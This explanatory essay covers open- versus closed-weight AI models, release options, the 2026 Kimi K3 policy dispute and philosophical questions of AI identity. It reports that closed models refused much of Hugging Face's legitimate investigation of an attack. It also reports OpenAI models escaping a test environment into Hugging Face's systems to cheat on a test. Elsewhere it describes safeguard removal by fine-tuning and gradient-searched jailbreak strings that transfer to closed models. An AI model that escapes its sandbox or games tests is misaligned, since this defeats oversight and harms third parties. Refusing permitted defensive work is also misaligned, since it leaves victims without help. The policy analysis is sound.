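# Open-weight and closed-weight AI models: what the difference changes for identity, deception detection, governance and the prevention of AGI

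## What model weights are and what releasing them changes

Open-weight and closed-weight AI models differ in who holds the trained system. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download the model, run it and modify it. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights on its own servers, or on those of hosts it has chosen, and other people can use the model only as a service. Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, is closed-weight. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models. Through 2026, companies and governments argued over whether developers should publish powerful models at all, and much of that argument depends on a few technical facts about what the published file contains.

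### Weights, training and inference

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model's architecture (the layout of its calculations) turns the complete list of weights $\theta$ and the text so far $x$ into a probability $p_\theta(t \mid x)$ for every token $t$ that might come next. To produce an answer, a computer works out these probabilities, uses them to pick a token, adds it to $x$ and repeats the process. Engineers call this inference. *Amazon joins frontier AI race* (Khaleej Times, 2026) describes it as the process "where AI systems answer questions or carry out tasks". A conversation doesn't change $\theta$, so whatever a chatbot seems to remember from ten minutes ago is in $x$.

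Training is what sets $\theta$. The developer takes a passage of real text, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and computes a loss, $L = -\log p_\theta(t \mid x)$, which is large when that probability was small. Then every weight moves slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. Developers repeat this update over trillions of tokens. Later stages reward good answers instead of correct next tokens, but they also change $\theta$. Developers do not set any of the weights by hand. Training takes a great deal of computing, and a person who downloads the weights gets the result without paying for it. For this reason, *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) singles out the weights as the component that matters most for governance.

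The files are large, so running a model takes a lot of memory, though less than one might guess. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion weights and runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, according to *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models. That leaves fewer than six bits for each weight. The smaller gpt-oss-20b needs 16 gigabytes of memory, which some consumer machines have. Amazon's much larger Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for any one token, as Anews reported in *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026). Using a fraction of the weights at a time saves calculation, but the machine still has to hold all of them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running its 816-billion-weight model on two desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of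 memory each. Most people don't have the hardware at home to run the biggest models, so they have to rent a machine.

Fine-tuning applies the same update rule to a finished $\theta$, using a smaller set of data, to change how the model behaves or what it can do. People do this on a very large scale. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the state of open models, counts more than 170,000 models that others have derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. A change that removes safeguards or adds harmful abilities is usually called tampering. Besides fine-tuning, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists deleting some of the weights and merging two models into one as forms of tampering.

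All of this requires having $\theta$. Without the weights, an outsider cannot compute the gradient in the formula above. Outsiders usually have black-box access to a closed-weight model through an API, which lets their programs send inputs to the hosted model and receive outputs. White-box access means being able to read and change the weights and the internal activity they produce.

Distillation is the exception, because it needs only a model's outputs. It trains a new model on those outputs, so that the new model picks up some of the old one's abilities. Others can therefore copy some of what a model can do even if its developer keeps the weights $\theta$ secret.

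### Open weights and open source

Özcan and colleagues list training data, code and weights as the three components of a model, and a developer can publish any of them without the others. Open-source AI in the strict sense means publishing enough of all three for other people to study and rebuild the model. People often call any downloadable model "open source", but someone who has only the weights can run and alter the model and cannot reproduce it.

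Very few developers meet the strict standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none included the required account of training data. A Swiss public consortium came much closer by releasing the weights, data and training code for a national model, which Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) calls unusual. Journalists tend to apply a weaker test. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, takes "open source" to mean public source code, so it counts the Chinese model Kimi as both open-weight and open-source.

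James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI calls releasing weights without data "open distribution". In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), he argues that without the training data, nobody outside can study how that data shaped a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly it represents different populations. That seems right. His further claim that researchers are left observing a finished system from the outside is too strong for open weights, because anyone who has $\theta$ can inspect every intermediate calculation, even without the model's training history.

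Licences also vary. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence. Ergo's licence is free but restricts resale by companies with more than $20 million in annual revenue (ABC Money, *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model*, 2026). Both models are open-weight because people can obtain their weights, whatever the licence legally allows.

### The steps between closed and open

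Developers have more than two options. The standard map of them comes from Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, who looked at how developers had released generative systems between 2018 and 2022 and arranged the methods along a line with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, API access, downloadable, and fully open. She treats the vetting of users as a separate choice that a developer can make at several of those levels, and fine-tuning through an API as an addition to ordinary API access. Spelled out as separate steps, the stretch of the line that matters most here looks like this:

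| Form of access | What an outsider can do | What the developer keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hosted chat | Type inputs and read outputs in a fixed interface | Weights, settings, filters, logs, choice of version |
| API | Send inputs from a program, with whatever settings the developer exposes | The same, apart from those settings |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Submit training data and use the altered model | The weights, including the altered ones, and sight of the data |
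| Download for vetted users | Hold, run and change the weights | The choice of first recipients |
| Public download | The same, for everyone | Licence terms |

The sharp break is between the third row and the fourth. In the first three rows, the developer can vet users and enforce the result. For example, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as its Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and only organisations that pass a verification programme and some enterprise customers can use it. Anthropic can end that access at any time. Vetting people for a download is much weaker, because a vetted researcher can send the file to someone who hasn't been vetted. For this reason, Solaiman calls gating unreliable as a technical mechanism, although she adds that it still creates some barrier.

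Fine-tuning through an API is a middle case between open and closed models. It gives outsiders much of the power to change a model, and Casper and colleagues note that several of the experiments showing how tampering breaks safeguards used fine-tuning APIs. But the altered model stays on the developer's machines, where the developer can inspect or delete it.

Some developers open a model in stages. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, the smallest first, while it studied possible harms. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends staged release to every developer that plans to publish weights. A staged release can fail if the weights leak early. Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but someone leaked them 12 days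 after the hosted release.

Engineers have also looked for technical compromises between open and closed release. One splits a model so that some of its layers run on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server, though Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden portion if it is small. Another publishes the model in encrypted form, so that only the developer can prepare inputs for it. Current methods for this work only on models with tens of millions of weights, over a thousand times smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

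### What the user gains and the developer loses

Unlike someone using an API, a person with a downloaded model can inspect it, modify it freely, run it without anybody watching, and copy and keep it.

Inspection matters mostly to researchers. Casper and colleagues point to the release of DeepSeek's R1, which let independent groups do safety research on a system close to the frontier without working for the company that made it. Freedom to modify covers the fine-tuning described above, but also basic settings. Through the API, a user of Claude Fable 5.2 cannot turn off its reasoning step, and Anthropic tells developers to leave out the usual settings for how randomly the model picks its tokens. Someone running an open-weight model can control both.

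People can run open-weight models unobserved, but many use them through hosting companies (Meta names seven API platforms for Muse Spark Open). A host can log and filter traffic just as a closed-weight developer does, but nobody has to use one. That option may be valuable to a person planning a crime as well as to a hospital that cannot send patient records elsewhere.

Keeping a copy of a model's weights matters because users can lose access to closed-weight models. These models have retirement dates, and Anthropic promises to keep Fable 5.2 available only until 9 November 2027. Access can also end sooner. Stanford HAI recounts that in 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models fully offline under an export-control order. An order like that would not disable a copy stored on someone's own disk.

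Each of these gains reduces the developer's control. A closed-weight developer can check who its customers are, watch for misuse, limit how fast anyone sends requests, and filter the model's inputs and outputs. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer can't see how that copy is used, and Casper and colleagues call it "trivial" for the user to disable any filters shipped with it. When the French company Mistral opened the weights of its Large 4 model in autumn 2026, it warned customers that the protections on its own API do not cover copies they run themselves, and that they have to build replacements. The Russian report *Мistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), which relays the warning, adds that Mistral keeps adjusting its own safeguards based on live monitoring. Safeguards trained into the weights remain in a downloaded copy unless someone trains them out.

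A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the power to update or withdraw the model, which Casper and colleagues illustrate with two releases by the same company. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its ChatGPT service. The update made the model flatter users and, as OpenAI conceded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. On 28 April OpenAI began to roll it back, which was simple because users had never held the weights. Every message to ChatGPT goes to servers where OpenAI decides which version answers, so the company could return users to the earlier version whether or not they wanted it.

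In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues put at over 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, the main public library of models. If somebody found a comparable fault in it, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask Hugging Face to take down the old one. That would help, since most people download models from there, but every existing copy would still work, and its owner could share it. OpenAI wrote in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could fine-tune the released models and that it would be unable to add mitigations or revoke access. It tested for this before release by trying such fine-tuning itself.

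The theft of a model's weights has the same effect as their release. According to the risk-management profile mentioned above, the developer cannot shut down what others build on the weights in either case. A developer's control over closed weights therefore depends on the security of the servers that store them.

### Who releases weights at the end of 2026

The strongest models are closed. According to TecAdmin's roundup, which draws on the vendors' own pages, the November 2026 flagships are available only through an API: Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, three Gemini 4 models from Google, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max.

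Most of the leading open-weight models come from China. Anews names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), MiniMax and Z.ai (which makes GLM) as the main developers there. Mistral is the best-known European developer. American companies returned to open weights late in the year, when Meta released Muse Spark Open on 15 October and Amazon released Ergo on 1 December.

Several companies have both open-weight and closed models, so most attempts to sort companies into open and closed camps fail. Amazon publishes the weights of Ergo but keeps its Nova models closed. OpenAI has gpt-oss, and Google DeepMind also has open-weight models. In November, Alibaba chose closed weights for the successor to Qwen3.8-Max, which Stanford HAI had listed in August among the most powerful open-weight models. Of the large developers named here, only Anthropic keeps all its models closed.

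The best open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. According to Mozilla's reading of a widely used index of model ability, the top four models on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. According to Hugging Face figures reported by 凤凰网, the leading open models are two to five months behind closed ones of similar performance, at least on some benchmarks. People will probably be able to download models similar in ability to today's closed ones within the year.

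### Four questions

The difference between holding a file and renting a service bears on four matters.

Releasing a model's weights raises questions about identity. If thousands of people hold copies of the same weights and half of them fine-tune theirs, it is unclear how many AIs there are and which one the developer released. The answer depends on whether "the same AI" means the same weights, the same virtual instance (the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of which hardware runs each step) or the same persona (the stable character a model presents).

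Another question is whether anyone can detect deception, meaning that a model outputs something it represents internally as false or misleading, in a way that serves some goal. Only white-box access shows those internal representations directly, and it is not yet known how much such access helps in practice.

Releasing weights also changes what a developer, a court or a government can still enforce once copies have spread widely. How much that matters depends on the release's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible.

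The last question is whether anyone could prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and whether publishing weights or keeping them closed would make a difference.

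## Three views of what openness changes

People have argued for years about whether developers should publish AI models. In July 2026, a Chinese model called Kimi K3 turned that argument into a dispute over American policy, and most of the large AI companies had to take a public position within about a week.

### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than twice as many as Amazon's Ergo. Moonshot AI conceded in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that the model "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", meaning Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Outside rankings roughly agreed, with one general index placing K3 third and another placing it second (Uren, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). In blind tests, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for building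 the visible part of websites (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). It was also fairly cheap, at $15 per million output tokens, against $50 for Fable and 87 cents for DeepSeek V4 (Fortune, 2026).

For the first eleven days, nobody outside Moonshot could download K3. The company sold access to it and promised the weights by 27 July, so the early alarm was about a cheap rival and what might happen once the weights came out. Even then, few people would be able to run the model themselves, since Moonshot recommends using at least 64 AI chips.

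On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the US government wanted to stop American companies from using models like K3. Officials had tried this in 2025, when the Commerce Department considered putting Chinese labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have required Americans to get a licence to access them. The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host a Chinese model only if they guaranteed its security and accepted liability for any breach. Colleagues who worried about stifling innovation blocked these plans, but by July 2026 some of them had left. One of Axios' sources thought an outright ban was less likely than slow pressure through procurement rules, threats of listing and public campaigns against companies that used Chinese models.

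Uren recounts that by the morning of 24 July, Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science and technology office, had publicly accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said publicly that sanctions would be "on the table". Moonshot denied the accusation, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*.

None of these plans covered all open-weight models. According to an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, nobody in Washington was pushing for a general ban on open-weight models. Officials were talking about Chinese models, most of which happened to be open-weight. Much of the public argument still went on as though a general ban had been proposed.

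Later on 24 July, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, used his first post on X to share the company's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face, urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and did not mention China. Lichtenberg's *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (2026) noted that day that OpenAI and Anthropic had not signed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*, that left Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline.

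The number of signatories grew quickly from 25 on 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which carries the same letter, gives a total above 270 for the following day. Just Security gives 179 but quotes a phrase that does not appear in this letter, so its count may be for a different letter.

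On Monday 27 July Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". In his view, a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition without stopping the people he worries about, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He asked the government for three other measures:

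- It should keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China and crack down on smuggling.
- It should deter distillation on an industrial scale.
- It should require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed.

Moonshot put K3's weights on Hugging Face the same day, under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). After that, a ban could have kept American companies from using K3, but it could not have recovered the copies.

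Each side accused the other of acting out of self-interest. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, had written before the letter that the leading closed labs wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition". According to a New York Times report relayed in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, and executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared the two companies would lock in their market position. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the newspaper that the fight was mostly about money and market power. He may be right about the motives, but they don't favour either side's factual claims, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells access to a closed one.

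The administration backed off for now. In August it adopted a framework under which companies can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. The framework does not cover open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) describes the question of Chinese models as "far from resolved".

### The case for keeping control

Amodei's worry about misuse has a longer academic version. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that developers should keep control of models with dangerous abilities. (They use "open-source" for any model whose architecture and weights are public.) Their argument, with Amodei's additions, goes roughly like this:

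1. Some AI models will soon be able to help people do extreme harm, for example by building a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure.
2. A developer can limit that help only while it holds the weights. People who download them can remove the safeguards, and nobody sees them do it.
3. Release is irreversible, so a developer that misjudges a model can't correct the mistake.
4. With models this capable, release helps attackers more than it helps defenders.
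5. Developers can provide most of the benefits of release in safer ways.

Therefore developers should not publish the weights of such models, at least at first.

The bar for "extreme" in premise 1 is high. Seger and colleagues give examples such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In 2023 they thought existing models arguably fell short of that bar, but they advised developers to assume that the next generation might meet it.

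Since then the hacking part of the premise has become less speculative. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing some of its models on cybersecurity tasks, with their safeguards switched off, when the models broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to cheat on the test. The damage was far less than Seger and colleagues had in mind. But Uren expects open-weight models to be capable of similar attacks soon, and he cites a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the best of them were four to seven months behind the frontier.

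For premise 2, Seger and colleagues describe several ways to get around safeguards. Some take almost no skill. For example, users could remove the safety filter from the image generator Stable Diffusion by deleting one line of code. Fine-tuning a model to be more dangerous is harder because it takes suitable data, computing power and about the knowledge taught in a graduate machine learning course.

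They also describe an attack developed on open models that works on closed ones. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to search automatically for strings of characters that make a model comply with harmful requests. Having the weights makes this search much easier, because an attacker can use them to calculate which changes to a string will weaken a refusal. The same strings also worked when the researchers added them to requests sent to GPT-4, Bard and Claude. So publishing one company's model can weaken the safeguards on another company's closed model. These models were from 2023, and the result doesn't establish that current ones share the weakness.

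Premise 4 is the most contested, because the opposite seems to hold for ordinary software. Publishing a program's source code helps attackers find bugs, but it also helps volunteers find them, and the maintainers can then fix the faulty lines and send everyone an update. Seger and colleagues think this process works less well for AI models at every stage. Finding a flaw takes more time and resources. Fixing it is often not straightforward, since there is no faulty line to rewrite. And nobody can make people who hold the old weights switch to the new ones, so attackers can keep using the old weights and have good reason to.

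In his Anthropic statement, Amodei also worries that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while a defence against it would take years even if everything went well. If he is right, giving attackers and defenders the same model wouldn't make them evenly matched, because defenders would still have to develop, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. He presents this as a worry to settle by testing.

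Premise 5 depends on what developers are willing to do. Seger and colleagues suggest staged release, special access for researchers and auditors, and giving more people a say in how companies develop AI. They admit that these options also have shortcomings. For example, an outside researcher with special access to a closed model still needs the developer's permission, and the developer may not want an embarrassing result.

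Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion covers only the most capable models, and only for a while. Seger and colleagues expect that some models will become safe to publish later, as society gets better at coping with them. Amodei's main concern is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and he thinks it is "irrelevant" to that danger whether anyone publishes the weights. He suggests that the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

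### The case for release

Nvidia and its co-signatories spend much of their letter on economics. They write that open weights let start-ups, universities and hospitals use advanced models without training their own, strengthen competition, and protect customers from dependence on a single supplier. Amodei says he agrees with much of this, though he limits the point about competition to "some use cases". The main disagreement is about two paragraphs on safety.

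The signatories argue in those paragraphs that criminals can break into closed models or misuse them, and that these models can go wrong in ways outsiders cannot detect. With open weights, they say, many separate teams can look for faults and develop safeguards. Attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of similar ability. If society relies on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure, and a handful of companies gain a great deal of power. The signatories conclude that openness may be one of the most important routes to safety, and that governments should respond to demonstrated harms without assuming that closed models are safer. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

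Their best example is the aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with Claude Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. The company said their guardrails "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one". It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. According to Hugging Face's account, quoted by Uren, the model worked through more than 17,000 recorded events and helped the investigators finish in hours what would usually take days. None of the stolen credentials or attack code had to leave the company's machines.

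This case is good evidence that a closed model's safeguards can hinder the victim of an attack, and that closed models aren't automatically under control, since the attackers were OpenAI's own models. It is weaker evidence that openness favours defenders overall, because a model that will analyse an exploit for the victim will presumably do the same for an attacker. Anthropic could also have dealt with the refusals by giving Hugging Face vetted access to a version with fewer safeguards, as it now does for some customers with Mythos 5.2. However, only a downloaded model could have kept the data on Hugging Face's own machines.

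Amodei objects to the claims that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. The signatories, however, wrote "may" rather than "necessarily" when they said that openness could be an important path to safety and that safety could depend on letting more people test the models. Both sides therefore present the safety effect as uncertain, and they differ over what a government should do in the meantime.

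James Landay of Stanford HAI raises a different objection. He shares the signatories' dislike of concentrated power and thinks relying only on closed models is no safer. But he doesn't think open weights are enough to solve either problem. Open weights let people run a model, he says, but they need open-source AI to judge whether the model deserves their trust, to improve it and to build on it.

His point weakens the letter's comparison with the open-source programmers of the 1980s. They shared source code, which others could read and use to rebuild the program. Model weights are more like the finished program without its source. If a team finds that K3 gives subtly bad advice on some subject, it can use the weights to study which internal calculations lead to the advice and to retrain its own copy. But without the training data, it may never find out where the problem came from, and it can't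 train the model again with the offending material left out.

Landay wants developers to meet the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which grades how much of a model its developer has published. That tier requires developers to publish the code, the tools and the training data, or at least an account of the data that outsiders can audit. Otherwise, he argues, the public has "traded one set of closed labs for another", because a few companies still decide what goes into the models people download. He would also like universities to build leading models.

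This objection is strong on trust, but Landay's remedy has two problems. The first is cost. Seger and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the computing for a frontier model cost between $10 million and $100 million, and they cited a projection of $1 billion to $10 billion in the coming years, which is more than most universities could pay. The second is misuse. Özcan and colleagues point out that releasing the data and code along with the weights also gives attackers more to work with, which would make a dangerous model easier to abuse.

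### The case for sorting models by capability and access

A year before K3, Özcan and colleagues argued that a model's danger depends on what it can do and who can do what with it. They considered "open or closed" the wrong question because knowing that a model is open-weight reveals little about either. In July 2025 they looked at the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face and found that some were about 400 times larger than others. Size is an imperfect guide to ability, but a rule that treated all ten alike would be too strict for the smallest, too lax for the largest, or both. They concluded that developers should open a model only as far as they can show is safe.

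They also think leaving the decision to each company doesn't work, and give an example from 2025. Anthropic judged that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might give real help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Around the same time, DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1, which scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. As Özcan and colleagues acknowledge, those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous than its scores suggest. Still, one company's caution achieves little if another releases an equivalent model, and without a shared standard nobody can tell whether that has happened.

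Under their proposal, the government institutes that test AI models would set thresholds for dangerous abilities, with help from specialists in fields such as biosecurity. Developers could publish models below the thresholds as they do now. Scientifically valuable models above the thresholds would go only to researchers with checked credentials, as medical databases such as UK Biobank share their records. Other people could use these models in a sandbox, where they could experiment without getting the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any of these kinds of access.

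The middle tier looks fragile because it gives people their own copies of the weights. Seger and colleagues recall that Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model only with researchers it had approved case by case, and that the weights leaked within a week. Medical databases face the same risk, but leaked model weights could do wider harm by giving anyone in the world a tool for making weapons.

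Seger and colleagues also call the choice between open and closed a "false dichotomy", and hardly anyone in this debate defends a strict choice between the two. But there is a reason to distinguish them. Publishing the weights removes the chance to correct a mistake, and the model's capability determines how much harm that mistake could do. A sensible rule would have to consider both capability and whether the weights are published.

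The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, also wants policymakers to stop treating openness as the problem, but it leans the other way on what to do when evidence is lacking. Its *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* calls the evidence that open models add risk "limited" and in some cases "speculative", and contrasts it with benefits that are already measurable. It cites an estimate that closed models cost six times as much as open ones on average. It also reports that the telecoms company AT&T uses open models for about a quarter of its AI work and expects that share to reach 80%.

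Özcan and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the developer. They agree that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model, but write that this "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety", since the first clear evidence could be a disaster. So two organisations can ask for rules that follow the evidence and still disagree about whether a developer may publish K3 now. For a small model, the American Action Forum's default seems right, because the benefits are real and the worst case is modest. That default is much harder to defend for a model near the frontier, where an error could do great and permanent harm.

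After K3's release, several people applied the same idea to Chinese models. Just Security proposes testing whether each capable model, American or Chinese, can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons or escape human control. A model that failed could not enter the American market, and the government could withdraw an approved model if later tests revealed a flaw. This is fairer than a ban based on nationality. But Amodei's objection to a ban also applies here, because criminals with a copy of a failed model would keep using it after law-abiding companies stopped.

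Amodei, too, proposes testing open and closed models equally, and he thinks tests should settle whether open models are riskier. However, the same test would be harder for an open model, because a closed model could pass with the help of its filters and of staff who watch for misuse. A fair test of an open-weight model has to assume that these safeguards will be absent, and Seger and colleagues recommend that assessors also consider how people might fine-tune it to cause harm. People who expect all open models to fail and people who expect most to pass could therefore both support identical rules for open and closed models.

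### Where they disagree about the facts

Some of the dispute is about values, such as how much risk is worth taking for cheaper software or less concentrated power. But much of it turns on questions of fact:

1. Is the model that people use the same one that somebody tested? Tests before release are useful only if the results still apply afterwards. Owners of an open-weight model can change it in thousands of different ways, while customers of a closed one have to take the developer's word for which version is answering them.

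2. Does having the weights help outsiders to find faults, and deception in particular? Nvidia and its co-signatories think it does. Landay thinks outsiders also need the training data and methods, and Seger and colleagues think that vetted researchers could learn much of what they need without a public release.

3. Can safeguards survive in a file that anyone can alter? Seger and colleagues wrote that no reliable method existed in 2023. Özcan and colleagues hope that research will produce one, and Amodei mentions promising work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separable modules.

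4. How much does a release add to what attackers can already do, and do defenders gain more from it? The letter's main example is hacking and Amodei's is biology, so it is possible that both are right.

5. Can a government enforce anything once the weights are public? Rules based on capability need an answer to this as much as a ban does. Amodei says that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means that the Chinese government would have to take part.

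6. Do closed weights really stay under the developer's control? The case for keeping control assumes that they mostly do. The signatories point to break-ins and undetected failures, and competitors may also resort to distillation.

7. Would publishing weights, or keeping them closed, affect who builds AGI or whether anyone can prevent it? Amodei thinks that access to chips largely decides which countries can build the most powerful models. The signatories want many organisations working at the frontier, which would spread power more widely and could also make it harder for anyone to stop.

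## What counts as the same AI, and whether release changes it

To find out whether people are using the model that somebody tested, we need a way to tell one model from another. Safety tests usually identify a model by its exact weights. But someone who says that she talked to the same AI yesterday, or that OpenAI killed it, may mean something other than those weights. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) defines what philosophers call the individuation problem as the problem of saying which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind. The paper adds that the problem arises even for someone who thinks a model's beliefs and desires are a useful fiction, since that person still has to decide what has them.

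### From the model to the thread

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the obvious answer that the AI we talk to is the model itself, meaning the function that its architecture and weights define. Beckmann and Butlin summarise his three reasons. A model in this sense is abstract and could exist without anyone ever running it. It doesn't change during a conversation, whereas the thing we talk to seems to. And the same weights can produce a patient tutor in one conversation and a villain in another, so no single set of beliefs and desires fits all their output.

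A physical instance, which is a particular piece of hardware running the model for some period, avoids the first two problems but matches conversations badly. A service may process your first message in New York, your second in Texas and your third in California, so you would be talking to three individuals in turn. Each of those machines is also handling other people's conversations, and may be playing a tutor in one and a villain in another at the same time.

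According to Beckmann and Butlin, Derek Shiller (2025) concludes from this that if we first pick out a physical system and then ask whether it has the organisation of a mind, we find no natural candidate, because no single machine corresponds to a conversation. He thinks it is more promising to start with the pattern of activity and use it to determine which hardware counts, however scattered that hardware is. This approach leads to the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* gives Chalmers's analogy of an Amazon shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world but is still one cart.

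Virtual instances also pose a problem, because some services send easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model within the same conversation. The user notices only one partner, but there are two models and so two virtual instances. Chalmers therefore prefers the thread, a chain of virtual instances in which each takes over the conversation from the one before. He wants the individual to last through the conversation, even if it is spread over several models and machines.

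### Whether attention joins one step to the next

Jonathan Birch (2025) rejects all of these candidates. A language model produces each token in a separate run through the network, called a forward pass. As Beckmann and Butlin report his argument, only the transcript and the similarity of the weights link one step of a conversation to the next. On one popular theory, people stay the same over time because their memories, intentions and character carry over from moment to moment. Birch thinks that a transcript is far too thin to provide that continuity, and that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. If anything in a language model is conscious, he argues, the only plausible candidates are single forward passes and the physical implementation.

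Beckmann and Butlin answer him by looking at how the network uses earlier text. For every token it processes, each part of the network called an attention head computes a key $k_i$, which works like an index entry, and a value $v_i$, which holds the information itself. The computer stores both in a cache. At a later token $t$ the head computes a query $q_t$, compares it with the stored keys, and takes in a weighted mixture of the stored values:

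$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the key. A later step therefore reuses what the network computed when it first processed each token, rather than rereading the transcript from scratch. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions, or 64,000 links. Each link carries 128 numbers, which makes about 8 million numbers for 100 tokens of text.

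Some of this material looks like a plan. When Claude was asked to rhyme with a line ending in "grab it", it wrote a line ending in "rabbit". Researchers found that a representation of "rabbit" was active at the line break, before Claude began the new line, and that it influenced each word that followed. Beckmann and Butlin think that this representation does much of what an intention does.

But I don't think the size of the cache refutes Birch. The network computes the cache from the transcript, so anyone with the transcript and the weights can rebuild it. Services routinely do this when a conversation moves to a new server. Birch could therefore say that the transcript and the weights already determine everything in the cache.

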